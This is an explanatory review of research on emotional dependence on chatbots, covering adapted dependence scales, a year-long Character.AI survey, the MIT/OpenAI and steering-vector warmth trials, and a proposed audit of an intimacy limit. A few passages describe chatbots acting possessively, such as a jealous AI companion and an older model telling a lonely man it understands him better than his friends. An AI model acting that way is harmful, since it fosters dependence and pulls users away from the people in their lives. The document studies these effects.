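### When the partner is a chatbot

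The ADS-9 has two parts, which Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues call "submission" (adapting and subordinating oneself to another person) and "craving" (an urgent need for that person). Fang and colleagues used only the craving part and reworded it to refer to a chatbot instead of a person.

Some statements change meaning when researchers replace "partner" with "chatbot". One describes unbearable emptiness when the chatbot distances itself. A partner can become distant during an argument, but a chatbot user may think of an outage, a refusal or an update. A user who has experienced none of these may disagree with the statement only because she doesn't know how she would feel.

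Another statement is about always needing the chatbot to be available. Someone who demands this of a partner may well have a problem, because no partner is always available. But chatbots are available almost all the time, and a programmer could agree with the statement because he uses one at work.

The statement about being emotionally dependent on the chatbot probably keeps its meaning best, but it relies on the user's own judgement, and the student who dropped her friends would disagree with it. None of the five craving items covers lost friends, so she could score low while the disabled man, who has not lost any relationships because of the chatbot, scores high.

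Relationships with chatbots also differ from those described in research on affective dependence. *I Can't Do without You*, a review of treatments for affective dependence, describes people who tend to choose rejecting, elusive or unattainable partners, whereas a chatbot can reply warmly at any hour. Sirvent-Ruiz, Moral-Jiménez and colleagues (2022), in *Concept of Affective Dependence and Validation of an Affective Dependence Scale*, treat some dependence on a partner as normal and call it pathological only when it causes excessive suffering to the person or those close to them. A high craving score doesn't establish that a chatbot has caused such suffering.

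The part that Fang and colleagues left out may matter for companion chatbots. The woman who told her jealous AI companion that her boyfriend was only her "boy best friend" was accommodating it, as people do with possessive partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* recommends measuring the comfort people seek from an AI separately from their sense of responsibility for it. Someone who keeps using a companion because she thinks it would suffer without her might not say she needs it.

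*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a 2026 study of adolescents, replaced references to partners in its questionnaire, revised statements that still sounded romantic, and had five experts rate the result. The average content validity rating was 0.96 out of 1, which shows that the experts considered the statements relevant and clear. The rating does not show whether teenagers with high scores are worse off.

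A stronger test would give the same people two versions of the questionnaire, one about a partner and one about a chatbot, and check whether the statements group together in the same way in both. Researchers would also interview some respondents about what they had in mind when they answered. They could then ask high scorers' friends or relatives whether the person had withdrawn from them.

### Scales made for chatbots, and the missing cut-off

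Newer scales avoid some of these problems because researchers wrote them for AI. Two of the five measures that Sahandi and Banks used to sort people into groups come from the 12-item Machine Companionship Scale. Banks developed it with the same 467 users and then tested it on another 249. She expected five aspects of companionship, but the answers formed two factors: enrichment (seven items) and feeling in step with the AI (five items). Their reliabilities were 0.93 and 0.92, measured by McDonald's omega, which is similar to alpha. The scale defines companionship as a positive experience, so a high score indicates closeness, not harm.

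*Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* measured problematic use in 677 people with a six-item scale. The researchers reworded statements about conversational AI to refer to generative AI in general. One item concerned failed attempts to cut down. The six items gave a single score with an alpha of 0.85.

In the largest test, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 19,484 Chinese students in grades 4 to 9 who had used generative AI (*Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*). They split the sample at random, looked for factors in one half and tested the resulting structure in the other. They also checked whether the scale works the same way for different groups, which is called measurement invariance. Without it, a difference between boys' and girls' scores might reflect how they read the statements.

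Researchers haven't agreed on common measures. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use, found that most studies questioned people only once. Ten used questionnaires their researchers had made themselves, and only three of those checked the questionnaire's structure with a factor analysis. Eight studies gave no explicit definition of problematic use. One of the new scales the review describes separates trust in what a language model writes from addiction symptoms such as withdrawal and tolerance, which would help distinguish practical from compulsive reliance.

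No cut-off for harm appears to be in general use. Fang and colleagues treat dependence as a matter of degree, and the 2026 review of chatbot scales says only that higher PCUS scores indicate greater severity. In the trial, a cut-off two standard deviations above the average would have been 1.9 on the PCUS, low enough to flag someone who disagrees with most of the statements.

Setting a useful cut-off score would require an independent judgement of which users are harmed. Clinicians could interview several hundred users without seeing their questionnaire scores, and researchers could then find the score that best separates those the clinicians judged harmfully dependent from the rest. The best cut-off might well differ between teenagers and widowers.

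### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States, and 439 of them again about a year later. All had used the service for more than a month before joining the study, and about half for more than a year, so the study can't show what happens when someone first starts using a companion chatbot.

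The researchers measured three kinds of engagement. Interaction intensity combined the time users spent on chatbots with attitudes such as whether they would regret the chatbots disappearing. Companionship use meant treating chatbots as social company, and self-disclosure meant how readily users confided in them. The researchers also scored well-being from 1 to 7, using six statements about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging.

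People who engaged more at the start generally still did a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensively also later used them more for companionship and confided in them more. Of the 331 people still using chatbots at follow-up, 173 had described them in terms of companionship at the start, and 217 did so at follow-up. This fits the gradual drift that Vecchione and colleagues heard about in interviews.

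#### People who quit and people who disappeared

The other 108 people had quit by the second survey, and the researchers set all three of their engagement scores to zero. This keeps them in the analysis, which matters because people who leave may fare differently from those who stay. But the lowest possible answer about self-disclosure is 1, so zero falls outside that scale. The researchers also standardized the intensity items, which makes zero the average. If they assigned the zeros after standardizing, the quitters would count as average users on intensity, and the paper doesn't report which step came first.

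The paper also describes the 108 quitters in one place as having left Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. Someone who had moved her companion to ChatGPT might count as a non-user under the first description. However, this coding doesn't seem to create the main result, because the links between engagement and lower well-being became somewhat stronger when the researchers left out the quitters.

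Drop-out is a larger concern, since 743 people didn't return. About 704 of them were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them, so few had declined the second survey. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intense use than those who didn't, so comparing the two surveys' averages directly would be a mistake. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the full first sample and 4.41 among those who returned, but much of that gap may have existed from the start.

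The researchers used a Heckman correction to adjust for this. They estimated each person's chance of returning from their first survey, then calculated a quantity called the inverse Mills ratio:

λ = φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*)

Here *z* is the person's estimated tendency to return, Φ(*z*) is the resulting chance of returning, and φ is the height of the normal curve at *z*. λ is 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance of returning and 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance. Including λ in the models of well-being adjusts for unusual results among people who returned despite a low estimated chance of returning.

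The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to their well-being. The researchers used the number of tasks each person had previously completed on Prolific. This variable may not meet that condition, since someone who completes thousands of online tasks may also spend more time alone. The correction also cannot recover what happened to someone who left Prolific after finding a job and new friends.

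#### From companionship to less human contact

The researchers then tested whether engagement was linked to lower well-being through less in-person time with other people. The table gives standardized coefficients, so −0.17 means that in-person time is 0.17 standard deviations lower when engagement is one standard deviation higher.

| Link | Interaction intensity | Companionship use | Self-disclosure |
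|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement at the start to engagement a year later | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Engagement a year later to in-person time | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| In-person time to well-being | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Engagement to well-being through in-person time | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Remaining link from engagement to well-being | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The fourth row is the product of the two rows above it. Its effects are statistically significant but tiny. Given the spread of the well-being scores, 0.02 standard deviations is about 0.03 of a point on the seven-point scale. Well-being at the start predicted well-being a year later far better, with a coefficient of about 0.74.

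Zhang and colleagues write that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the link between engagement and well-being, but by their coefficients it accounts for only about 30% of that link. The rest of the link was no longer statistically significant, which doesn't show that it was zero. Among people who were still using chatbots, it remained significant for intensity and self-disclosure.

The result for companionship also depends on how the researchers measured it. For the measure in the table, they used a language model to analyze how people described their relationships with chatbots. When the researchers used people's own ratings of their companionship use, sustained use had no statistically significant link with well-being.

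The unclear order of events is a more serious problem. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell. The lower three rows of the table use measures of engagement, contact and well-being taken at the same time. Someone who became depressed in the spring might see fewer people and talk to chatbots more by the summer. A man who lost his job would spend less time with colleagues, which the question counted as in-person contact, and might become unhappy and spend more time online.

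The researchers also simulated people's chatbot use between the two surveys by averaging the two measurements with different weights. The link between use and well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave the first survey more weight. Well-being was therefore more closely tied to chatbot use at follow-up than to use a year earlier.

### Which comes first, loneliness or use?

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey by much of the same group, questioned Character.AI users only once. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with small social networks who sought emotional support from chatbots had lower well-being. This could be because chatbots make isolated people unhappier, or because unhappy, isolated people turn to chatbots.

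Repeated surveys allow researchers to test both possibilities, for example with two equations:

later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier use

later use = *c* × earlier use + *d* × earlier loneliness

If *b* is positive, people who use chatbots more become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If *d* is positive, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more. Both can be true. The Character.AI study didn't test whether well-being predicted later use, although its two surveys collected the data needed to do so.

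In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They tested whether social use of chatbots predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted use. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

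One explanation is that chatbot use affects how isolated someone feels without changing their wider social life. Another is that the broader measure, which the researchers describe as more stable, changes too little in a year to show a small effect. Answers to a single question also vary more by chance, so the result based on one question needs to be replicated.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls it intuitive that lonelier people turn to AI and finds it more surprising that using AI could make people lonelier. The two researchers urge caution because their analysis was exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns instead of testing a prediction set in advance. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* adds that all the answers were self-reported. The evidence that loneliness leads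 to chatbot use is plausible and fits users' stated motives. The evidence that use deepens loneliness is weaker, and neither study suggests a large effect for the average user.

#### What more surveys could settle

Surveying the same people several times lets researchers compare each person with herself. If one woman is always lonelier than her neighbour and always uses chatbots more, researchers can't tell from that difference whether one causes the other. They learn more if she repeatedly becomes lonelier after months in which she used a chatbot more than usual, because things that don't change, such as her upbringing, can't explain those increases.

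Surveys that follow users over time don't rule out other causes that change during the study. If a user breaks up with her boyfriend in March, talks to ChatGPT more in April and feels lonelier by June, the surveys will show that her use rose before her loneliness did, but the break-up could have caused both. Researchers can ask about break-ups, bereavements and lost jobs, but they can't anticipate every relevant event.

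How often a study surveys users, and for how long, also affects what it can detect. Someone may open a chatbot within minutes of feeling lonely, feel better for an hour and become gradually more isolated over two years. A yearly survey would miss the hour of relief, and a month of daily surveys would end too early to show the growing isolation.

A better follow-up study would recruit people before they start using chatbots and ask about human contact in every survey. It would also keep surveying those who quit, including any who switch to another product.

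## Randomized trials of chatbot use

In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who gets which chatbot. The groups differ at the start only by luck, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. Chat logs and surveys alone can't support this inference, and trials support it only for what the researchers assigned. The most widely known finding from the MIT and OpenAI trial is about how long people chose to talk, which the researchers did not assign.

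### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who completed the study exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a chatbot with a neutral voice or one with a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each participant to have open-ended, personal or impersonal conversations. This produced nine groups, with about 109 completers in each. The researchers used the four questionnaires described in the previous section to measure loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

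The October 2025 abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. The March 2025 version had reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though the advantage shrank among heavy users, and that personal conversations went with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. The March coefficients for voice, text and conversation type are therefore not a sound basis for policy.

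Some of the March differences may have been due to chance. Comparing two kinds of voice with text, and two types of conversation with a third, on four outcomes requires 16 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, nearly one of these on average would be significant even if nothing had any effect, and tests of how each condition interacts with time create more opportunities for false positives.

The null result does not rule out small differences, which the trial could easily have missed. With about 327 people per modality and a standard deviation of 0.73 on the dependence scale, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 points between two modalities. A difference between two of the nine combinations would have had to be about 0.28 points to have the same chance of being detected.

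One finding remained after the revision. Whichever version of the chatbot they had, participants who chose to use it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they spent less time with other people. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also tended to score higher on dependence and problematic use.

### Why the minutes mislead

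The randomized trial is no better than a survey for determining whether long use harms people, because the researchers did not assign participants to different lengths of use. A break-up or a lost job could explain both the longer use and the loneliness.

The assigned conditions also changed how long people talked. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for time (holding it constant) when comparing the three groups can distort the comparison in two ways.

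If the engaging voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them dependent, then adjusting for time spent talking removes this effect and makes the voice look harmless.

Adjustment can also create an effect from nothing. Suppose half the participants are lonely and score 2.0 on dependence whatever chatbot they get, while the other half score 1.2. The average is 1.6 in every group, so the type of chatbot makes no difference. But people talk for longer with the voice:

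| | Lonely participants (score 2.0) | Other participants (score 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 minutes a day | 3 minutes a day |
| Engaging voice | 9 minutes a day | 6 minutes a day |

Among people who talked for six minutes, the text users are lonely and score 2.0, while the voice users are not lonely and score 1.2. Voice therefore appears to cut dependence by 0.8 points, although in this example it has no effect on dependence. The March version reported a pattern in this direction, with voice looking better than text after adjustment for time.

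The same problem affects a result that seems relevant to redirection. A classifier found reminders of human connection most often in the text condition, at 23%, yet text was associated with more dependence than voice after adjustment for time. This is a reason not to assume that reminders work, but it doesn't show that they are useless or harmful. The researchers did not randomly assign reminders, text differed from voice in many other ways, and the comparison again held time constant.

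The trial provides a rough check on whether extra minutes of chatbot use do harm. Random assignment to the engaging voice instead of text increased use by 1.8 minutes a day. If each extra minute did serious damage, the engaging-voice group should have ended up worse off, but it was not significantly worse off. This is weak evidence against harm, because 1.8 minutes is very little and the voice might have had some benefit that offset the harm.

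### The missing group and the late baseline

All 981 participants used a chatbot, so the trial can compare versions of ChatGPT with each other but not with using no chatbot. If every group had become lonelier over the 28 days, the cause could have been ChatGPT, the time of year or answering questions about loneliness. The last two would also have affected a group with no chatbot, so including one would have helped separate out ChatGPT's effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that such a group is also missing from what it considers the two strongest studies of whether AI companions worsen social skills or replace human contact.

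The researchers also took their baseline measure of dependence after the first week. If the engaging voice raised dependence by 0.2 points in that week and then held it there, an analysis using the week-one score as the baseline would show no effect. The trial was therefore least able to detect attachment that forms quickly.

Another weakness is that about 61% of recruits did not complete the study. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but if people who disliked speaking aloud left the voice groups while similar people stayed in the text groups, the groups no longer matched at the end.

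### Warm and cold versions of one model

The largest trial so far directly varied the chatbot's manner, from cold and formal to eager for a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings are open to researchers, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these participants, 89% completed the study.

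The team produced these versions with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers worked out another list, the vector, that pushes replies towards humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of investment in the user. They then added it in different strengths:

new activations = old activations + λ × vector

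At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at λ = 1 its replies are the most relationship-seeking, and at λ = −1 they are relationship-avoiding. Kirk and colleagues preferred adjusting λ to giving the model written instructions because it allows finer control and participants can't easily undo it through conversation. A separate study with 297 people confirmed that the replies seemed steadily warmer as λ rose, without becoming much less coherent.

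The trial also randomized whether people discussed emotional subjects or British policy debates, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
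| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health after a month, in standard deviations | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health after a month, in standard deviations | +0.04 (not significant) |

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. As the weeks passed, people also felt less understood, especially by the warm versions, and sadder at the end of conversations. A company that trains its model on ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will like a very warm chatbot a month later.

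Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (λ = 0.5) and fell at λ = 1, perhaps because the chatbot's displays of feeling put people off. Using test prompts and an automatic grader, Kirk and colleagues placed the median model released in 2025 at about λ = 0.28, not far below the peak. An intimacy limit that forbids only extravagant declarations of love would still allow the moderate warmth that produced the most attachment.

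#### Is it dependence?

Kirk and colleagues argue that people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from research on addiction. Over the month, ratings of wanting rose and ratings of liking fell for 23% of participants. The researchers estimate that giving people a warm rather than a cold model would lead one more person in every 23 to show this pattern, or one more in every 11 if their conversations were also emotional.

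Those numbers are less alarming than they sound. If liking and wanting had each risen or fallen at random, about a quarter of people would have landed in each of the four possible groups. Users of the warm versions also gave higher liking ratings at the start, so their ratings had further to fall. That alone would put more of them in the worrying group, whose liking fell while their wanting rose. "Wanting" meant sadness when conversations ended, and that sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. Neither rating measures harms such as missed work or lost friendships.

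As a behavioral measure, participants could spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did so. The rate was highest for the moderately warm version but also fairly high for the coldest, so warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others.

#### Did four weeks help or harm?

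A month with a warm chatbot rather than a cold one probably had very little average effect on emotional health in either direction, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. A warm chatbot improved people's mood just after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy. To judge whether this was harm or a missed benefit, the team compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, a month earlier. The emotional group was no different from them and the policy group was 0.09 standard deviations better off, which would suggest a missed benefit. But participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, and the confidence interval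 printed for the 0.09 figure, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats had mostly no effect, though it made people slightly more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend. New York's Article 48 restricts the use of personal details from earlier sessions with minors, presumably because lawmakers think memory deepens attachment. This month-long trial in adults gives that idea little support, but the result might differ for a 14-year-old or after a year of shared history.

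### Word games, strangers and a wellness app

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a group that was not assigned to use a chatbot, which the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing online word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots, which the first author checked, and on average they did their task on 6.6 days a week. In all, 155 people finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games.

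The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a score for belonging and satisfaction with one's social life), or in how much they thought their daily task had affected their relationships. After one week and after two, the Replika group expressed a stronger wish for company and support, at about 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with 1.46 to 1.49 for the word-game group. The difference had disappeared by day 21. It is unclear whether a stronger wish for company is beneficial, since it might lead people to see a friend or only make them more aware of having none.

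A trial of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so its results don't rule out a modest effect on loneliness. For security, the researchers also told the Replika group to avoid disclosing sensitive information. This was sensible, but it may have kept participants from confiding in the chatbot, which is what makes a companion chatbot matter to people.

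People who thought of Replika as more humanlike said it had done more for their relationships with family and friends, with a strong correlation of 0.71 on day 21. But seeing Replika as humanlike had no significant link with the social health score, which was based on users' answers about their social lives. Some people who saw the word games as having a mind also reported a larger social impact from them, which suggests that part of the Replika correlation reflects how people fill in questionnaires.

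Four weeks after the study, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they were still using Replika or playing the word games they had been assigned. Those assigned word games were more likely to have continued. Most people randomly assigned a companion chatbot evidently don't form a habit of using it within three weeks. This is weaker evidence about people who seek one out because they are lonely.

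Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a person in a trial that was preregistered, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness over time and worked better than daily chats with a highly supportive chatbot. The comparison was not quite even, because the human pairs had met briefly face to face and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, as De Freitas notes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. However, a human peer's ability to introduce someone to other people is a real advantage.

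The result suggests that a company could offer more than advice by matching isolated users, such as the disabled man, with another person to text each day.

De Freitas also describes two trials with more favourable results. In his team's experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up across sessions. In a six-week trial, students given a wellness-oriented companion app reported better well-being, less loneliness and more connection to their university than students without it.

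### Where the trials disagree

| Trial | Comparison | Loneliness or well-being | Attachment or habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 28 days | Versions of ChatGPT | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Warm or cold model | No lasting difference | More sadness at endings with the warm model |
| Guingrich and Graziano, 21 days | Replika or word games | No significant difference | Word games more habit-forming |
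| Li and colleagues | Chatbot or human peer | Human peer worked better | – |
| De Freitas's team, one week | AI companion, used daily | Relief after sessions, without build-up | – |
| Student trial, six weeks | Wellness app or no app | Better with the app | – |

Much of the apparent conflict in the findings on loneliness comes from differences in when researchers measured it. De Freitas's team and Kirk and colleagues both found that people often feel better right after a conversation, but most of the trials find no benefit weeks later.

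The student trial is the exception, possibly because its app was designed to improve well-being, whereas Replika is sold as a companion. But the control group received no app, and students who know they have been given something meant to help may report feeling better for that reason alone. The word games in Guingrich and Graziano's trial partly guard against this, because both groups had a daily task.

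The disagreement over attachment is harder to resolve. Changing ChatGPT's voice had no significant effect on dependence, while changing Llama's warmth increased several signs of attachment. A difference of six points on a 0 to 100 scale equals about 0.24 points on a 1 to 5 scale, and the MIT and OpenAI trial could probably have detected a difference that size between two modalities. One explanation is that an expressive voice changes a chatbot much less than a steering vector does, because the words may still be fairly neutral. The questions also differed. Feeling a little sad when a conversation ends is common and mild, whereas the dependence scale covers being unable to bear losing the chatbot, and most people chose the lowest answers.

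Kirk and colleagues also found slightly worse emotional health after emotional conversations, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant effect of personal conversations, but the results are compatible because that trial was smaller and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more.

None of these trials tested a break reminder, a redirection policy or an intimacy limit as a company would introduce it. Kirk and colleagues came closest, and their results help researchers plan such a test.

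### A trial that would audit one policy

Suppose a company plans a modest limit on how intimate its general-purpose assistant can be with users. The assistant may be kind and talk about feelings, but it may not express affection unprompted, use pet names or say it will miss the user. The company claims that the limit reduces harmful dependence, and an auditor wants to check that claim.

The researcher assigns half the participants to the assistant with the limit and half to the same assistant without it. Everything else, including memory, voice and crisis replies, stays the same. She measures participants' dependence before the assignment and again after three months. The first measurement is possible if they already use the assistant.

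The number of people she needs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. A reasonable choice is 0.1 points on the dependence scale. That is what would result if half the users moved one answer out of five by a single step. It is also less than half of the rough 0.24 points between the warm and cold versions of Llama, and a modest limit should do less than turning a warm chatbot cold. The standard formula for each group is:

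*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation (0.73) and *d* is the difference (0.1). The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. She would need about 836 people in each group to complete the trial. If participants dropped out at the same rate as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, she would have to recruit about 2,170 per group. If she kept 89% of them, as Kirk and colleagues did, she would have to recruit only about 940, so spending money on retention would be more effective than spending it on recruitment.

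Adjusting for dependence scores from before the trial can also reduce the number of participants needed. If scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.6, the adjustment cuts that number by 36%, to about 535 people completing the trial in each group. This adjustment is safe because the limit can't have affected a score taken before it began. The auditor should not adjust for minutes of use, which the limit may well change.

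The auditor also has to count people who leave. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 users per group, 100 users in each group are strongly attached and score 3.0 on dependence, while the rest score 1.4, so the average is 1.56. If the limit drives half of the attached users to a companion app and the auditor surveys only those who remain, the average falls to 1.48. The policy would seem to achieve most of the target without making anyone less dependent. She should therefore survey everyone, keep them in their randomly assigned groups and ask about dependence on any chatbot, not only this one.

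A lower dependence score isn't enough to show that the policy succeeded, because a lonely woman may depend less on a colder chatbot but become lonelier. The auditor should state in advance that the policy passes only if dependence falls, loneliness doesn't rise, and time with other people doesn't fall. The dependence scale doesn't cover lost friends or missed work, so the auditor should ask participants about those separately and, with their consent, also ask a friend or relative.

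#### Whom to recruit

Most users of a general assistant have almost no dependence to reduce, so a trial of typical users could miss a policy that works well for a few. If the limit lowers scores by half a point for one user in ten and does nothing for the rest, the average falls by only 0.05 points, and detecting that drop requires about 3,340 people per group to complete the trial. If the auditor recruits only users the limit affects, about 63 per group are enough, even if their scores vary more widely, with a standard deviation of 1.

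In practice she can't identify them so precisely. She could invite people who score high on a short questionnaire, or people who have tried to cut down and failed. Inviting people a company's classifier has flagged would be quicker, but the invitation would reveal that the company has been labelling their private conversations, and most of the flags might be wrong. Including a sample of ordinary users alongside a high-scoring group would also show whether the limit annoys or upsets people who were doing well.

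Existing users may also be distressed at losing the affection they were used to, as Replika's users were in 2023. Their distress in the first weeks could make a limit look harmful even if it might suit new users. New users would not experience this loss, but they have no earlier dependence score. The auditor could recruit both groups and analyse them separately, though this would require a larger trial.

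#### Withholding a safeguard

In a randomized trial of intimacy limits, half the participants go without a limit that may protect them. This is defensible while informed people still disagree about whether such limits work. Having the limit can also carry a risk. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the coldest version of the chatbot left more people feeling worse after a goodbye than any other version did. A company that imposes an untested limit on all its users is also experimenting on them, but without a comparison group and usually without their consent.

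The argument doesn't extend to crisis lines or replies trained for suicidal users, which both groups should have because withholding them could lead to a death. Researchers also can't withhold safeguards the law requires. From 2027, California will prohibit companion chatbots from simulating romance with children, so a trial there could not give some children a version that does. Teenagers elsewhere would normally need a parent's permission to take part, which would exclude a gay teenager who confides in a chatbot because he can't confide in his parents.

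A delayed start reduces the disadvantage to the comparison group. The company gives half the participants the usage limit now and, if it works, gives it to the others after three months. An independent committee can review the results partway through and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. Participants whose answers suggest serious trouble should get help at once, whichever group they are in, even though this makes the groups harder to compare.

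If the auditor tells participants that she is testing whether a chatbot's affection makes them dependent, they may watch themselves and answer differently. When she asks for consent, she can truthfully say that the chatbot's manner may vary, that she will ask about their mood and relationships, and that they may leave at any time. She can explain what the trial was testing once it ends.

Researchers also have to plan how a trial ends. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness rose most in the last week, as people prepared to lose a chatbot that the researchers had given them. Participants may grow fond of the warmer assistant, so researchers should tell them on the first day when it will change, and give them a copy of their conversations.

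## Testing a model's replies before and after release

A reply test gives a model a set of difficult conversations and counts how often its answers comply with the developer's written policy. Because the test needs no users, it can catch a bad model before anyone relies on it. But it doesn't measure anything about the people who use the model. ChatGPT could answer the nurse kindly every night, never claim to need her and sometimes ask after her sister. Every reply would pass, yet by spring she might be talking to it for two hours a night and no longer calling her sister.

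### From a policy to a compliance rate

The developer starts from a written policy, such as OpenAI's guides to sensitive conversations, and collects conversations that are likely to draw out a bad reply. OpenAI builds its sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. Many of these conversations are very long and already contain poor replies from an older model. Suppose an older model has told a lonely man that it understands him better than his friends do, and he answers that he may as well stop seeing them. The new model has to write the next reply, and to do this well it must depart from the tone of earlier replies that appear to be its own.

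A grader then marks each reply as compliant or not. Clinicians can do this, but their time is expensive, so OpenAI uses language models for routine scoring. The compliance rate is the share of replies marked compliant. OpenAI runs these tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so the rate measures the model alone.

Ordinary conversations are much easier than the ones in such a test, so a 5% failure rate on it doesn't mean that users get a bad reply 5% of the time. Building the test from an older model's failures also favours newer models, which may fail in different ways that the test doesn't cover.

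### OpenAI's results of October 2025

When OpenAI added emotional reliance to its release tests, it reported three results for the updated GPT-5:

| Who or what judged the replies | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grader, over 1,000 hard conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 97% compliant, up from 50% |
| Clinicians, 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Estimate from live traffic | GPT-5 of August 2025 | About 80% fewer non-compliant replies |

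OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more precise figures for the first result, a rise from 50.7% to 97.6%. The failure rate therefore fell by about 95%, from 49.3% to 2.4%.

The improvement looks much smaller when clinicians judge it. Part of the gap may come from the comparison with GPT-4o, which may have given fewer bad replies than the August GPT-5. The clinicians' 42% reduction is also purely relative. It could mean a fall from 50 undesired replies in 100 to 29, or from 10 to about 6, and OpenAI doesn't say in its post which is closer. The automatic grader probably also rates the new model too highly, because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance. Of the three results, the clinicians' is the most credible judgement of quality, though they too were working for OpenAI.

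### How far clinicians agree

Clinicians who graded the same replies reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who decided by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure that removes the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If clinicians judge half of the replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.71 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.42 at the low end of the agreement range and 0.54 at the high end, or about halfway between chance and full agreement.

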